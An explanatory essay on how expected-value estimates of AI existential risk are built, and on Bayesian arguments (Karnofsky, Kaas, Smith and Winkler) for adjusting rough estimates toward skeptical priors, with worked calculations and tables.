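# Skeptical priors, Pascal's mugging and expected-value estimates of AI risk

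## What goes into an expected-value estimate for reducing AI risk

Arguments for spending money to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often rely on an expected-value calculation. Someone estimates how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much a given sum would lower that probability, then multiplies by the number of lives at stake. Because that number is so large, the result is usually large even when the probabilities are small, and work on AI safety can then look like a better use of money than almost anything else a donor or government could fund. But nearly every input is a guess, and philosophers, economists and charity evaluators disagree about whether such an estimate should guide spending and policy.

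Policymakers already hear estimates of AI risk and of how much to spend on reducing it. A model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones implies that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the exact figure is unknown but far above current spending. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders called on senators to meet about the danger after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade.

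### Basic terms

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue mission with a 10% chance of saving 50 people and a 90% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of five lives, although it will never save exactly five. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, tells people to pick the option with the highest sum of this kind. ("Utility" is a number for how good an outcome is, and it need not rise in step with the number of lives.)

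The probabilities in these calculations are degrees of belief. They measure how strongly someone believes that a catastrophe will happen, because nobody can calculate a frequency from past AI catastrophes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* relates degrees of belief to betting: someone who is 75% confident of rain should find $75 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

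A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before considering a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the set they hold afterwards. Suppose one person in 100 has a certain disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and 9% of people who don't. The prior probability that a random person is ill is 1%. Of 1,000 people, about nine ill and 89 healthy ones test positive, so the posterior after a positive test is nine in 98, or about 9%. To get this result, we apply Bayes' rule: we discard every possibility the evidence excludes (here, everyone who tested negative) and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Although the test is fairly good, a person who tests positive is still probably healthy because the prior was low.

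An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed everyone would qualify, as would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, but a war that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would not. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to keep the term mainly for extinction, since most of the debate about AI concerns it. The choice affects an expected-value estimate because extinction kills everyone alive, while a permanent dictatorship might kill comparatively few.

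### The estimate, factor by factor

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill argue that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future, and reducing AI risk is one of their main examples. They concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and they build their estimate from two judgements.

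One input is the baseline risk, the probability that an AI catastrophe happens at all, which many people call p(doom). Greaves and MacAskill put the probability of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction at 0.1% or more over the coming century. They regard this as highly conservative because, in their reading, expert judgement tends to fall between 1% and 10%. Such estimates can differ enormously even for familiar machines. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100 per launch (Price 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*).

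Greaves and MacAskill also estimate the share of the risk that an action removes. They judge that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avoid catastrophe in at least 1% of the scenarios where it would otherwise occur. This 1% is arguably less well supported than their baseline risk, because they cite surveys for the baseline but offer only their own assessment for the 1%.

Multiplying 0.1% by 1% gives 0.001%, or one in 100,000. This is the difference-making probability, the probability that a given action averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. They call it "a lower bound of one in 100,000 on a plausible credence". A credence is a degree of belief, so the figure is a floor on what they think someone could reasonably believe, not a measurement or their best guess.

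The estimate also depends on the size of the loss. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If a catastrophe would kill all of them, a one in 100,000 chance of preventing it is worth about 82,000 expected lives, and at a cost of $1 billion that is roughly $12,000 a life. Taking the estimate at face value means acting as if $12,000 were the true cost per life, without correcting for how weak the inputs are. The 82,000 figure is an average over a 99,999 in 100,000 chance that the spending prevents no catastrophe and a one in 100,000 chance that it saves everyone.

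Greaves and MacAskill also count future people. Their most restricted estimate is 10^14, or 100 trillion, which corresponds to 10 billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, about as long as a typical mammalian species lasts. Replacing 8.2 billion with that figure means the same $1 billion saves a billion expected lives, at $1 each. The cost per life falls by a factor of about 12,000, although the assumptions about AI are unchanged. They put the cost of saving a life with antimalarial bednets at around $4,000, so this one substitution reverses the comparison with global health spending. Their main estimate is 10^24 future people, which makes every $100 as valuable as saving a trillion lives.

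The calculation for people now alive assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. Greaves and MacAskill consider a wider set of outcomes, including an AI that takes over and settles the stars, and an authoritarian leader who uses AI to make a regime permanent. Counting lives is a rough simplification for these outcomes, because either world could have a large population and the loss would lie in how badly those lives went.

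### The chance that the model is wrong

The last factor is easy to leave out because it sits outside the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report on some danger never really supplies the probability of the catastrophe. It supplies the probability of the catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then:

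P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is realistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model on which between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

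Their main case was the safety of particle colliders, where physicists had calculated minute risks. When an estimate is that close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher, so allowing for error in the argument raises the probability. They note that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. But that holds only if the argument is very unlikely to be flawed, and arguments about AI catastrophe are much less secure than collider physics. If someone estimates a 10% risk, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the estimate rests on a flawed argument and that the risk is negligible if it does, the probability drops to about 5%.

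The same formula applies to the benefit of spending. If there is an even chance that Greaves and MacAskill are wrong about how money reduces the risk, and the money does nothing if they are, the one in 100,000 becomes one in 200,000 and the price doubles to about $24,000 a life. If the money does harm when they are wrong, the second term is negative and could cancel the first. Greaves and MacAskill think it is overly pessimistic to assume that spending is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

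The table shows how much the result varies when one input changes. In the last row, three inputs change at once, to a combination that Greaves and MacAskill say is low enough to defeat their argument. They call that combination unreasonable, but say this is contentious.

| Inputs | Difference-making probability of $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running example: 0.1% baseline risk, 1% of it removed, 8.2 billion lives | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | about $12,000 |
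| Baseline risk of 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 4.1 million | about $240 |
| Share removed of 0.001% | 1 in 100 million | 82 | about $12 million |
| Even chance that the model is wrong and the money does nothing | 1 in 200,000 | 41,000 | about $24,000 |
| 10^14 future lives | 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion | $1 |
| 0.001% baseline risk, 0.001% of it removed, 10^14 future lives | 1 in 10 billion | 10,000 | $100,000 |

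Economists use much the same ingredients. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a rule for the share of national income, s, that a society should spend on reducing the risk, counting only people now alive:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

"Effectiveness" here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones sets it at 0.01, sets the risk at 1%, and values an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption. The product is 1.8%. In a fuller version of the model, with a central guess for each input, the best share of GDP to spend is 15.8%. Jones then drew the main inputs at random from wide ranges 10 million times. The best share averaged 8.1%, and in 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low or the spending did little to reduce it. Each run finds the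 best share for someone who knows the inputs, so the 8.1% average is not necessarily the best share for someone who doesn't know them.

### Where "speculative" and "tiny" apply

Critics object that these estimates are speculative or that they depend on tiny probabilities. Either objection can apply to any factor in the estimate, and a reply that answers it for one factor may not answer it for another.

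The baseline risk is speculative in that there is no record of similar events to check it against, but it isn't tiny on most of the figures proposed in the debate. The difference-making probability is much smaller, and it shrinks with the budget. A donor who gives $10,000, and whose money works as well per dollar as the billion in the running example, has a one in ten billion chance of averting the catastrophe. The same project can therefore seem to have a small chance of success when a government funds it and an absurdly small one when an individual does, even though the cost per expected life is $12,000 in both cases.

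Tiny probabilities can also be part of the estimate of the stakes, where they are harder to see. Greaves and MacAskill give a middle estimate of 10^18 future people. They explain that one way to reach it is to assign a one in a billion chance to a future in which humanity fills the solar system with 10^27 lives, and no chance to anything larger. Someone who uses that estimate and quotes only a one in 100,000 chance of success has left out the one in a billion chance. The chance that the money averts a catastrophe and the enormous future then follows is the product of the two, or one in 100 trillion.

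Thorstad (2025), a philosopher and critic of longtermism, disputes this part of the calculation in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. Thorstad objects to giving a strong claim about the far future a probability of, say, 1% without new evidence. Countless such claims compete and can't all be true, so most of them must have very low probabilities. On this view, anyone who assigns a substantial probability to a vast and lasting future has to argue for it. The objection doesn't affect the $12,000 figure, which counts only people alive today.

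One of the two main objections to taking the estimates at face value is that a rough estimate is weak evidence, so people should combine it with a skeptical prior. The rougher the estimate, the further it should move toward that prior. The classic statement of this objection is *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), from the charity evaluator GiveWell. The objection applies to the product of all the inputs, and most strongly to whichever input has the least evidence behind it, such as the 1% share of risk removed in the running example.

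The other objection is that acting on the product is a form of Pascal's mugging, a case where a tiny probability of a finite but enormous payoff dominates an expected-value calculation, contrary to common sense. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper uses their numbers to say that it might seem fanatical to spend $1 billion on a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the money could help many people now with near-certainty. This objection concerns the probability of making a difference and any small probabilities included in the estimate of the stakes.

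The main reply, which Price makes, is that Pascal's mugging isn't really relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". These probabilities are baseline risks, not estimates of how much an intervention would reduce the risk.

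## Adjusting an estimate toward a prior

The argument for pulling a rough estimate toward a skeptical prior comes mainly from GiveWell's 2011 post by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky objected to what the post calls "explicit expected value" reasoning, in which someone multiplies several guesses to estimate a charity's value per dollar, V. They admit that V is very rough, but because it seems as likely to be too low as too high, they treat it as the expected value and rank it against other options. They account for doubts only by discounting V. If the charity might waste 75% of the money, they reduce its value to a quarter of V, which may still be higher than the value of any other option.

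One of Karnofsky's examples came from Will Crouch (now Will MacAskill), co-author of the estimate in the running example. In 2010 Crouch defended a deworming charity that spent about 74% of its money on deworming programs. According to published figures, deworming cost $3.40 per disability-adjusted life year (a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death). Crouch argued that even if the charity wasted all its other spending, the cost would rise only to $4.60, still far better than the same source's figures for bednets. Karnofsky objected that this argument took the $3.40 literally. GiveWell had also met many people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because any imaginable probability of success would give them the highest expected value.

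Karnofsky had several informal objections to this way of reasoning. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you guess wildly that giving the $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If you rank the options by estimated value alone, you let the child drown. Charities would also have a reason to hide their results, since details could only lower a high theoretical estimate. And if people believed that trying to control the weather had an enormous expected value, they would find it hard to justify paying to study whether it worked. Karnofsky trusted these objections more than the mathematics that follows, and expected to keep them even if the mathematics turned out to be flawed.

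Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, replied in a comment on GiveWell's post that the mistake is calculating expected value badly, not maximizing it. That seems right, because a careful expected-value estimate for the medical research would already account for how weak a wild guess is as evidence. Karnofsky's formal argument is best read as a method for getting closer to that estimate.

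### A few perfect reviews against many good ones

Karnofsky thought restaurant reviews showed the problem most clearly. If a new restaurant has three Yelp reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75, the older one is the safer choice despite its lower average.

BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, dealt with this by adding ten imaginary average reviews to each beer's real ones. The average across its list was 3.66 stars, so a beer with v reviews averaging R stars got this score:

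score = (v × R + 10 × 3.66) / (v + 10)

Under the same rule, the new restaurant scores 3.97 and the older one 4.70. The new restaurant would need 35 perfect reviews to overtake the older one.

The number ten is a judgement call. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing ten over one or 100, and Karnofsky believed that the site had once used a higher number and that lowering it changed the rankings dramatically. Applying the method to charities is harder, because nobody knows the average that would replace 3.66.

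### The formula

Karnofsky needed another way to weigh a cost-effectiveness estimate, because it has no review count. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. The model assumes that the true values of different projects and the errors in their estimates both follow normal distributions (bell curves).

Write θ for the true value of a project and x for the estimate of it. The prior for θ has mean m and standard deviation s, and the error in the estimate has mean zero and standard deviation e. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density at each possible θ is proportional to its prior density times the density of getting the estimate x if θ were the true value:

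posterior(θ) ∝ exp(−(θ − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(x − θ)² / 2e²)

The two exponents add up to a quadratic in θ, which means that the posterior is also a normal distribution. Its mean is at its peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero:

(θ − m) / s² = (x − θ) / e²

Solving for θ gives the adjusted estimate:

posterior mean = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its inverse variance (one divided by the square of its standard deviation). A rough estimate has a large e, so it gets little weight. BeerAdvocate's rule has the same form. Its ten imaginary reviews amount to assuming that the variance among single reviews of a beer is ten times the variance among the beers themselves.

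Karnofsky's examples measure value in standard deviations of the prior. Zero is the value of an average project, not of a useless one, and 1 is the value of a project better than about 84% of the others. With m = 0 and s = 1, the formula simplifies to x / (1 + e²). An estimate of 10 then falls to 5 if its error is 1, to 1 if its error is 3, and to about 0.1 if its error is 10. So two people with the same prior and the same initial estimate can reach conclusions that differ by a factor of 50 because they disagree about how reliable the estimate is.

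When GiveWell's post appeared on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the example in which the estimate has an error of 1. The prior makes values near 10 almost impossible, while the estimate does the same for values near 0. If the model were right, the chance of seeing an estimate that high would be less than one in a trillion. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who did see one should conclude that the prior or the estimate was wrong, rather than compromise on 5. This is a good objection to that example, although another commenter pointed out that the example was only meant to show what the adjustment does. The objection does not apply when the error is 10, because an estimate of 10 is then unremarkable. Estimates of the benefits of AI safety work are much more like that case.

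### When a larger claim counts for less

Karnofsky then considered estimates so rough that the error is as large as the estimate itself. If a calculation gives X and has an error of X, the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X. Putting e = X into the formula gives:

adjusted estimate = X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 adjusts to 0.5, the expression's maximum. A claim of 2 adjusts to 0.4, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Above X = 1, a larger claim gives a lower expected value because the weight on the estimate falls roughly with the square of X.

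Karnofsky offered this adjustment as a way out of Pascal's mugging, and as a reason to distrust a more common kind of caution. Someone who thinks a calculation is 99.99% likely to be worthless might count only 0.0001X. If X is a million, they still end up with 100, while the formula gives about one millionth. A large enough claim can outweigh any fixed discount. Karnofsky made the same complaint about the allowance for flawed arguments in *Probing the Improbable*, because nothing in that method ensures that the discount is larger when the estimate is rougher or further from the prior.

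The result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. If the error stayed fixed, a larger estimate would always adjust to a larger value. In a comment on *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky's follow-up GiveWell post from later in 2011, Ord doubted that the error should grow so fast and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. With an error of X/2, the adjusted value still falls eventually, after peaking at 1 when the claim is 2. With the square root, it becomes X / (1 + X), which keeps rising but stays below 1.

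Karnofsky defended making the error proportional to the estimate, X, because this keeps constant the chance that a rough calculation should have come out at zero, so a larger answer doesn't make the method look more reliable. If the error were the square root of X, an estimate of 100 would have an error of 10. Zero would then be ten standard deviations away, which is far too confident for such a calculation. Karnofsky also found the result intuitive, because if a calculation showed that bednets save a life for $0.0001, the natural reaction would be to look for the mistake. He conceded that the proportional rule can't be exactly right, since it would make estimates close to zero extremely precise. Proportional error seems the better assumption for calculations that could fail completely, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

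The formula also gives absurd results if the prior and the estimate count different things. The running example gave 82,000 expected lives for people now alive and a billion with future people included. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 82,000 lives per billion dollars, and that the error is always as large as the estimate. The estimate for people now alive has X = 1, and the formula adjusts it to 41,000 lives. The estimate that includes future people has an X of about 12,000, and the formula adjusts it to about seven lives. But if future lives are good, counting the benefits to future people can't make the same project worth less. The mistake is to judge an estimate that includes future people by a prior that covers only present ones. The prior has to include future people too, for every other use of the money, which would probably make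 it much wider.

### Why several lines of evidence matter

Rough estimates become more useful when several of them agree. In the follow-up post, GiveWell kept the same prior and supposed that n independent estimates all come out at X, each with an error of X. Their average is still X, but independent errors partly cancel, so the error of the average is X/√n. Putting that into the formula gives:

adjusted estimate = nX / (X² + n)

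This expression reaches its maximum, half the square root of n, when X equals the square root of n. With four estimates, the maximum is 1, at a claim of 2. With 100 estimates, the maximum is 5, at a claim of 10.

| Claimed value (X) | 1 estimate | 4 estimates | 25 estimates | 100 estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
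| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

Going from one estimate to 100 only doubles the adjusted value for a claim of 1, but multiplies it by about 50 for a claim of 10. So there is more to gain from checking more extravagant claims, and Karnofsky concluded that people with poor information should work on improving that information before they refine their calculations. GiveWell asked that a charity's estimated cost-effectiveness pass some threshold, and beyond that preferred charities whose claims held up when examined from many different angles. Karnofsky compared this approach to investigative journalism.

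One estimate with an error of X/2 is worth four independent estimates with an error of X. Repeating the same estimate doesn't help. Karnofsky warned that formal calculations of cost-effectiveness are usually far from independent, since they tend to use the same data and make the same simplifications. If the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of estimates is worth no more than two independent ones. If ten calculations of the value of AI safety spending all use Greaves and MacAskill's 1% for the share of risk removed, they contain only one guess about that input.

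### The optimizer's curse

Adjustment matters more when someone compares many options and picks the one that looks best. The chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased. Smith and Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which gave the problem its name.

Suppose a foundation is considering ten projects that, unknown to it, are all worth exactly 0. It estimates each project's value with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the foundation funds the project with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most favorable error. The chance that at least one worthless project is estimated above 1 is 82%. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, so the foundation should expect the project it funds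 to fall short of its estimate by that much.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. It averages 0.85 for three options and about 2 for thirty. It shrinks slowly as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with different true values. When the gap between those values equals the standard deviation of the error, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is still 0.54. When the gap is twice as large, they pick the best option 92% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.21.

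The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the optimizer's curse is an over-optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) relates it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the contractor who wins with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the costs. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the same prior fits all the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, though it isn't as good as its estimate suggests.

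Adjusting estimates toward a prior can change which project looks best when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A speculative project has an estimate of 4 with a standard error of 3, and a well-studied one has an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1. After adjustment, the speculative project is worth 0.4 and the well-studied one is worth 1. Ranking by raw estimates tends to put the least understood projects at the top.

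Like Karnofsky, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior before choosing. If the true values of the ten projects vary with a standard deviation of 1 instead of all being 0, the highest estimate averages about 2.18, and the project with that estimate is worth about 1.09 on average. The formula halves every estimate in this case, which removes the average disappointment. In practice, it works this well only if the prior and the assumed error are about right.

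Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, applied the point to AI soon after Karnofsky's first post. Muehlhauser argued that Karnofsky would be justified in some skepticism about a complex analysis that gave an AI risk project an astronomical expected value. How much skepticism is justified depends on how the project was found. A donor who surveys dozens of causes and picks AI safety because it has the highest estimate has good reason to worry about the curse, especially since the errors in estimates for AI safety are much larger than those for bednets. The curse is less relevant to a government that looks at AI risk because its job is to protect the public, since it didn't select the risk for having a high estimate. The ordinary adjustment for a rough estimate still applies.

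### When the estimate already includes a prior

Adjusting an estimate can also be a mistake, because the person who made it may have adjusted it already. Suppose an analyst's raw calculation gives 10 with a standard error of 1. The analyst has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so reports 5. If a reader with the same prior takes the 5 for a raw measurement and adjusts it again, the estimate drops to 2.5 without any new information, because the prior has been counted twice. That reader should leave the figure at 5. A more skeptical reader, whose prior has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, should work back to the raw 10 and adjust that, which gives 2, whereas adjusting the reported 5 would give 1.

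Whether the objection holds depends on whether the reported number is a raw or an adjusted estimate. Raw estimates are unbiased if, among all projects truly worth 2, the estimates average 2. Adjusted estimates are accurate if, among all projects estimated at 2, the true values average 2. Only raw estimates need to be adjusted toward the prior. Medical trial results and figures calculated from cost data are normally raw.

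According to Ord's comment on GiveWell's post, Giving What We Can (the organization Crouch spoke for in the exchange about deworming) informally weighted estimates toward its prior when forming its own views, but published the raw figures because it had no other computed numbers. A donor who adjusted the published figures would not have corrected for optimism twice, but one who marked down the organization's considered opinion might have.

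Estimates of AI risk are harder to classify. Their inputs are degrees of belief, which should already reflect everything the person knows. Greaves and MacAskill chose their 0.1% baseline risk to be conservative, so a reader who lowers it because such figures tend to run high may be repeating a correction the two already made. This objection is much less convincing against adjusting the product of the inputs. People can judge each factor sensibly without asking how often projects that promised such a high return have delivered it. That record is evidence about the whole project, and none of the factors includes it.

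Further investigation can test whether estimates already include enough skepticism. If they do, it should raise them about as much as it lowers them on average. Karnofsky found that the more GiveWell investigated a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found, so those estimates needed more adjustment than they had received. GiveWell could run this test because it was possible to investigate the charities' results, but nobody can yet run it on the claim that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI.

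### Why Karnofsky preferred judgement

Karnofsky didn't want donors to apply the formula to real charities. The formula needs a prior, and a prior needs a reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a base rate. For a deworming charity, the reference class could be other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, and Karnofsky had no average for any of them. The formula also needs the size of the error, which is another guess. Karnofsky thought the brain draws on many reference classes at once, and that a written prior would leave out most of this information because people can name and justify only a small part of it.

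Karnofsky admitted that people can use a gut feeling as an excuse to believe what they want, and that outsiders can check a formula more easily, but judged that very rough formulas lose more in accuracy than they gain in transparency. Instead of calculating, Karnofsky relied on a few habits, such as asking for more evidence when a proposal requires more money or effort, and being slow to accept conclusions that conflict with common sense. Karnofsky also rejected the argument that someone with only a weak prior can take rough estimates more or less literally, because everyone has seen the results of some of their own actions, and even that is informative compared with a very noisy estimate.

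Amodei agreed, and compared explicit expected-value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which would be valid in principle but would go wrong in any real attempt. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) goes further and rejects understanding all uncertainty in terms of precise probabilities. That objection would apply to Smith and Winkler's remedy as well as to the estimates it is meant to correct.

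There are good reasons to doubt intuition too. Jonah S., a commenter on GiveWell's post, pointed out that the true values of charitable projects may differ by many orders of magnitude, and that people often miss such differences when they rely on intuition alone. Another commenter, Tobi Fankhänel, cited research by the psychologist Robyn Dawes in which very simple formulas predicted outcomes better than experts' overall judgement. Karnofsky answered that those formulas have little in common with expected-value calculations, which are often complicated and full of guesses. That is fair, but it doesn't show that intuition does better than a rough adjustment with an explicit prior.

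Intuition seems especially unreliable for AI risk. Someone who has assessed hundreds of health charities has some sense of how often large claims hold up, but nobody has comparable experience of preventing human extinction. Two people relying on intuition may also never discover that they are using different priors, whereas writing the priors down would show the disagreement. Ord accepted the need for an adjustment but thought a normal prior was wrong for extreme cases. Replying to such criticisms under the follow-up post, Karnofsky wrote that what matters most is whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. It falls much faster under a normal prior, but it may not under a heavy-tailed prior, which gives extreme values a low but not negligible probability.

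## How the choice of prior decides the result

Kaas (2013) replied to Karnofsky in detail in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. Kaas accepted that rough estimates may need adjusting, but argued that the adjustment defeats the case for existential risk charities only if the prior nearly rules out high returns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, funded the post and had a stake in the answer, since Karnofsky had publicly criticized it the year before. However, much of the argument consists of short calculations that readers can check.

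The simplest example is an imaginary charity that invents "metawidgets". Its work is about equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and has a one in 10,000 chance of being worth 100. The possibility that it is worth 1 contributes 0.5 to the expected value, and the possibility that it is worth 100 contributes 0.01. An analyst then studies the charity and reports a value of 100. The analyst's method finds the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, so a report of 100 is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as if it is 0 or 1. The report therefore raises the second contribution from 0.01 to 0.04, and the charity's expected value is still only about 0.54.

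But if the prior chance of a value of 100 had been one in 100, the expected value after the same report would have been about 4.4. The two outcomes contribute equally to the expected value when the prior chance is one in 800, so anyone who wants to dismiss the analyst's report has to explain why the prior chance is lower than that.

### What a normal prior rules out

Under the normal prior in Karnofsky's examples, the density ten standard deviations above the mean is e^−50, or about 10^−22, of the density at the center. The follow-up model combines this prior with very weak evidence. When the error is as large as the estimate, an estimate of X favors a true value of X over zero by only 1.65 to 1 (the square root of e), whether X is 1 or 1,000. For a claim of 10, the prior favors zero by more than 10^21 to 1, so no estimate of this quality could change the result.

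To test whether anyone really holds such a prior, Kaas suggests imagining a magical coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that people today can protect, and is fair otherwise. Each head doubles the odds of such a future. Someone with a prior of 10^−22 would need more than 70 heads in a row to think it as likely as not. If 30 heads would persuade you, your prior can't be much below one in a billion.

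A normal prior also fits past evidence poorly. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on existential risk, pointed out that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. A normal distribution puts only about one value in 30,000 more than four standard deviations above the median, and about one in 800 billion more than seven. If the standard deviation were as large as the value of a typical project, a project 100 times as good would be 99 standard deviations above the median. Someone who held that prior firmly would have to conclude that the evidence for vaccines was a hoax or a mistake.

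Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked with Karnofsky, objected in a comment under Kaas's post that the prior should describe how much good people could reasonably have expected from a project beforehand, not how much it turned out to do. Markets may price shares sensibly even though some rise a hundredfold, because perhaps nobody could have picked those shares in advance. The objection weakens the argument from famous past successes in general. It is a weaker defence of the normal prior against the example of vaccination, because donors today can read the evidence before they give and still find returns of that size.

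### The charity doomsday argument

Shulman also argued that a normal prior has absurd implications for the future. Kaas sets out this "charity doomsday argument" in three steps:

1. If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a lasting advanced civilization, then some efforts to prevent catastrophes, such as tracking asteroids, are immensely cost-effective.
2. On a normal prior, it is overwhelmingly unlikely that any charity is immensely cost-effective.
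3. So humanity is almost certainly heading for early extinction, stagnation or an otherwise cramped future.

Nobody should believe the conclusion on these grounds, since the usual results of charitable spending are very weak evidence about whether civilization will last. Shulman thought a log-normal prior, which allows much larger values, had a milder version of the same problem.

Asteroid tracking is a useful example because its numbers are relatively firm. Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen about once every 100 million years, so the chance of one in a given century is about one in a million. If such an impact would kill everyone, preventing it for a century saves an expected 10,000 or so lives, counting only people alive today. Surveys that ruled out an imminent impact of this size cost roughly $100 million, or $10,000 per life saved. Kaas compared this with $1,000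 per life for international aid. The surveys are as cost-effective as aid if protecting humanity's whole future is worth ten times as much as saving everyone alive today.

Karnofsky didn't find the doomsday argument compelling. He argued that humanity might survive because the risk of extinction is low, because many scattered actions reduce it, or because the most important projects would find funding anyway. An extra donation to one of today's charities need not be immensely valuable in any of these cases. That is a fair answer for a donor deciding where to give, but it doesn't explain how a normal prior could accommodate the asteroid surveys, if Kaas's rough figures are anywhere near right.

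### Log-normal priors

Karnofsky said that the argument would work with a log-normal prior as well as a normal one. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, which suits quantities that differ by factors of ten or 100. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, about one project in 44 is at least 100 times as good as the median, so a project as good as vaccination is no longer extremely improbable.

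Now suppose someone claims that a project is worth 1,000,000, and the error in such claims has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. In powers of ten, the prior mean is 0, the claim is 6, and the two standard deviations are 1 and 2. The formula for a normal prior applies to these logarithms:

center of posterior = 6 / (1 + 2²) = 1.2

variance of posterior = 1 / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 0.8

The median of the adjusted value is 10^1.2, or about 16. The expected value is higher because the distribution has a long upper tail. The expected value of a log-normal distribution is 10^(center + 1.15 × variance), where 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of ten. That gives 10^2.12, or about 132. The same formula gives an expected value of about 14 for the prior.

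This is a cut by a factor of about 7,600, but the claim has still raised the project's expected value from 14 to 132. Making the claim 1,000 times larger multiplies the adjusted value by about four. Guy Srinivasan, whose comment Kaas cites, noticed that people can miss this if they read Karnofsky's graphs as showing logarithms. Averaging the logarithms and then converting back gives 16 here, which understates the expected value by a factor of eight.

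Karnofsky replied that rerunning the original analysis with log-normal distributions, including the correct formula for the mean, hadn't changed the result much. He gave no figures, but one assumption that would produce this is that the error grows with the claim. The last column of the table uses that assumption, so a claim of a million has an error of six orders of magnitude, a claim of a billion has an error of nine, and so on. The second column is in standard deviations of the normal prior, and the last two are in multiples of the median project.

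| Claimed value | Normal prior, error as large as the claim | Log-normal prior, error of two orders of magnitude | Log-normal prior, error growing with the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 33 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 132 | 19 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000000001 | 526 | 18 |

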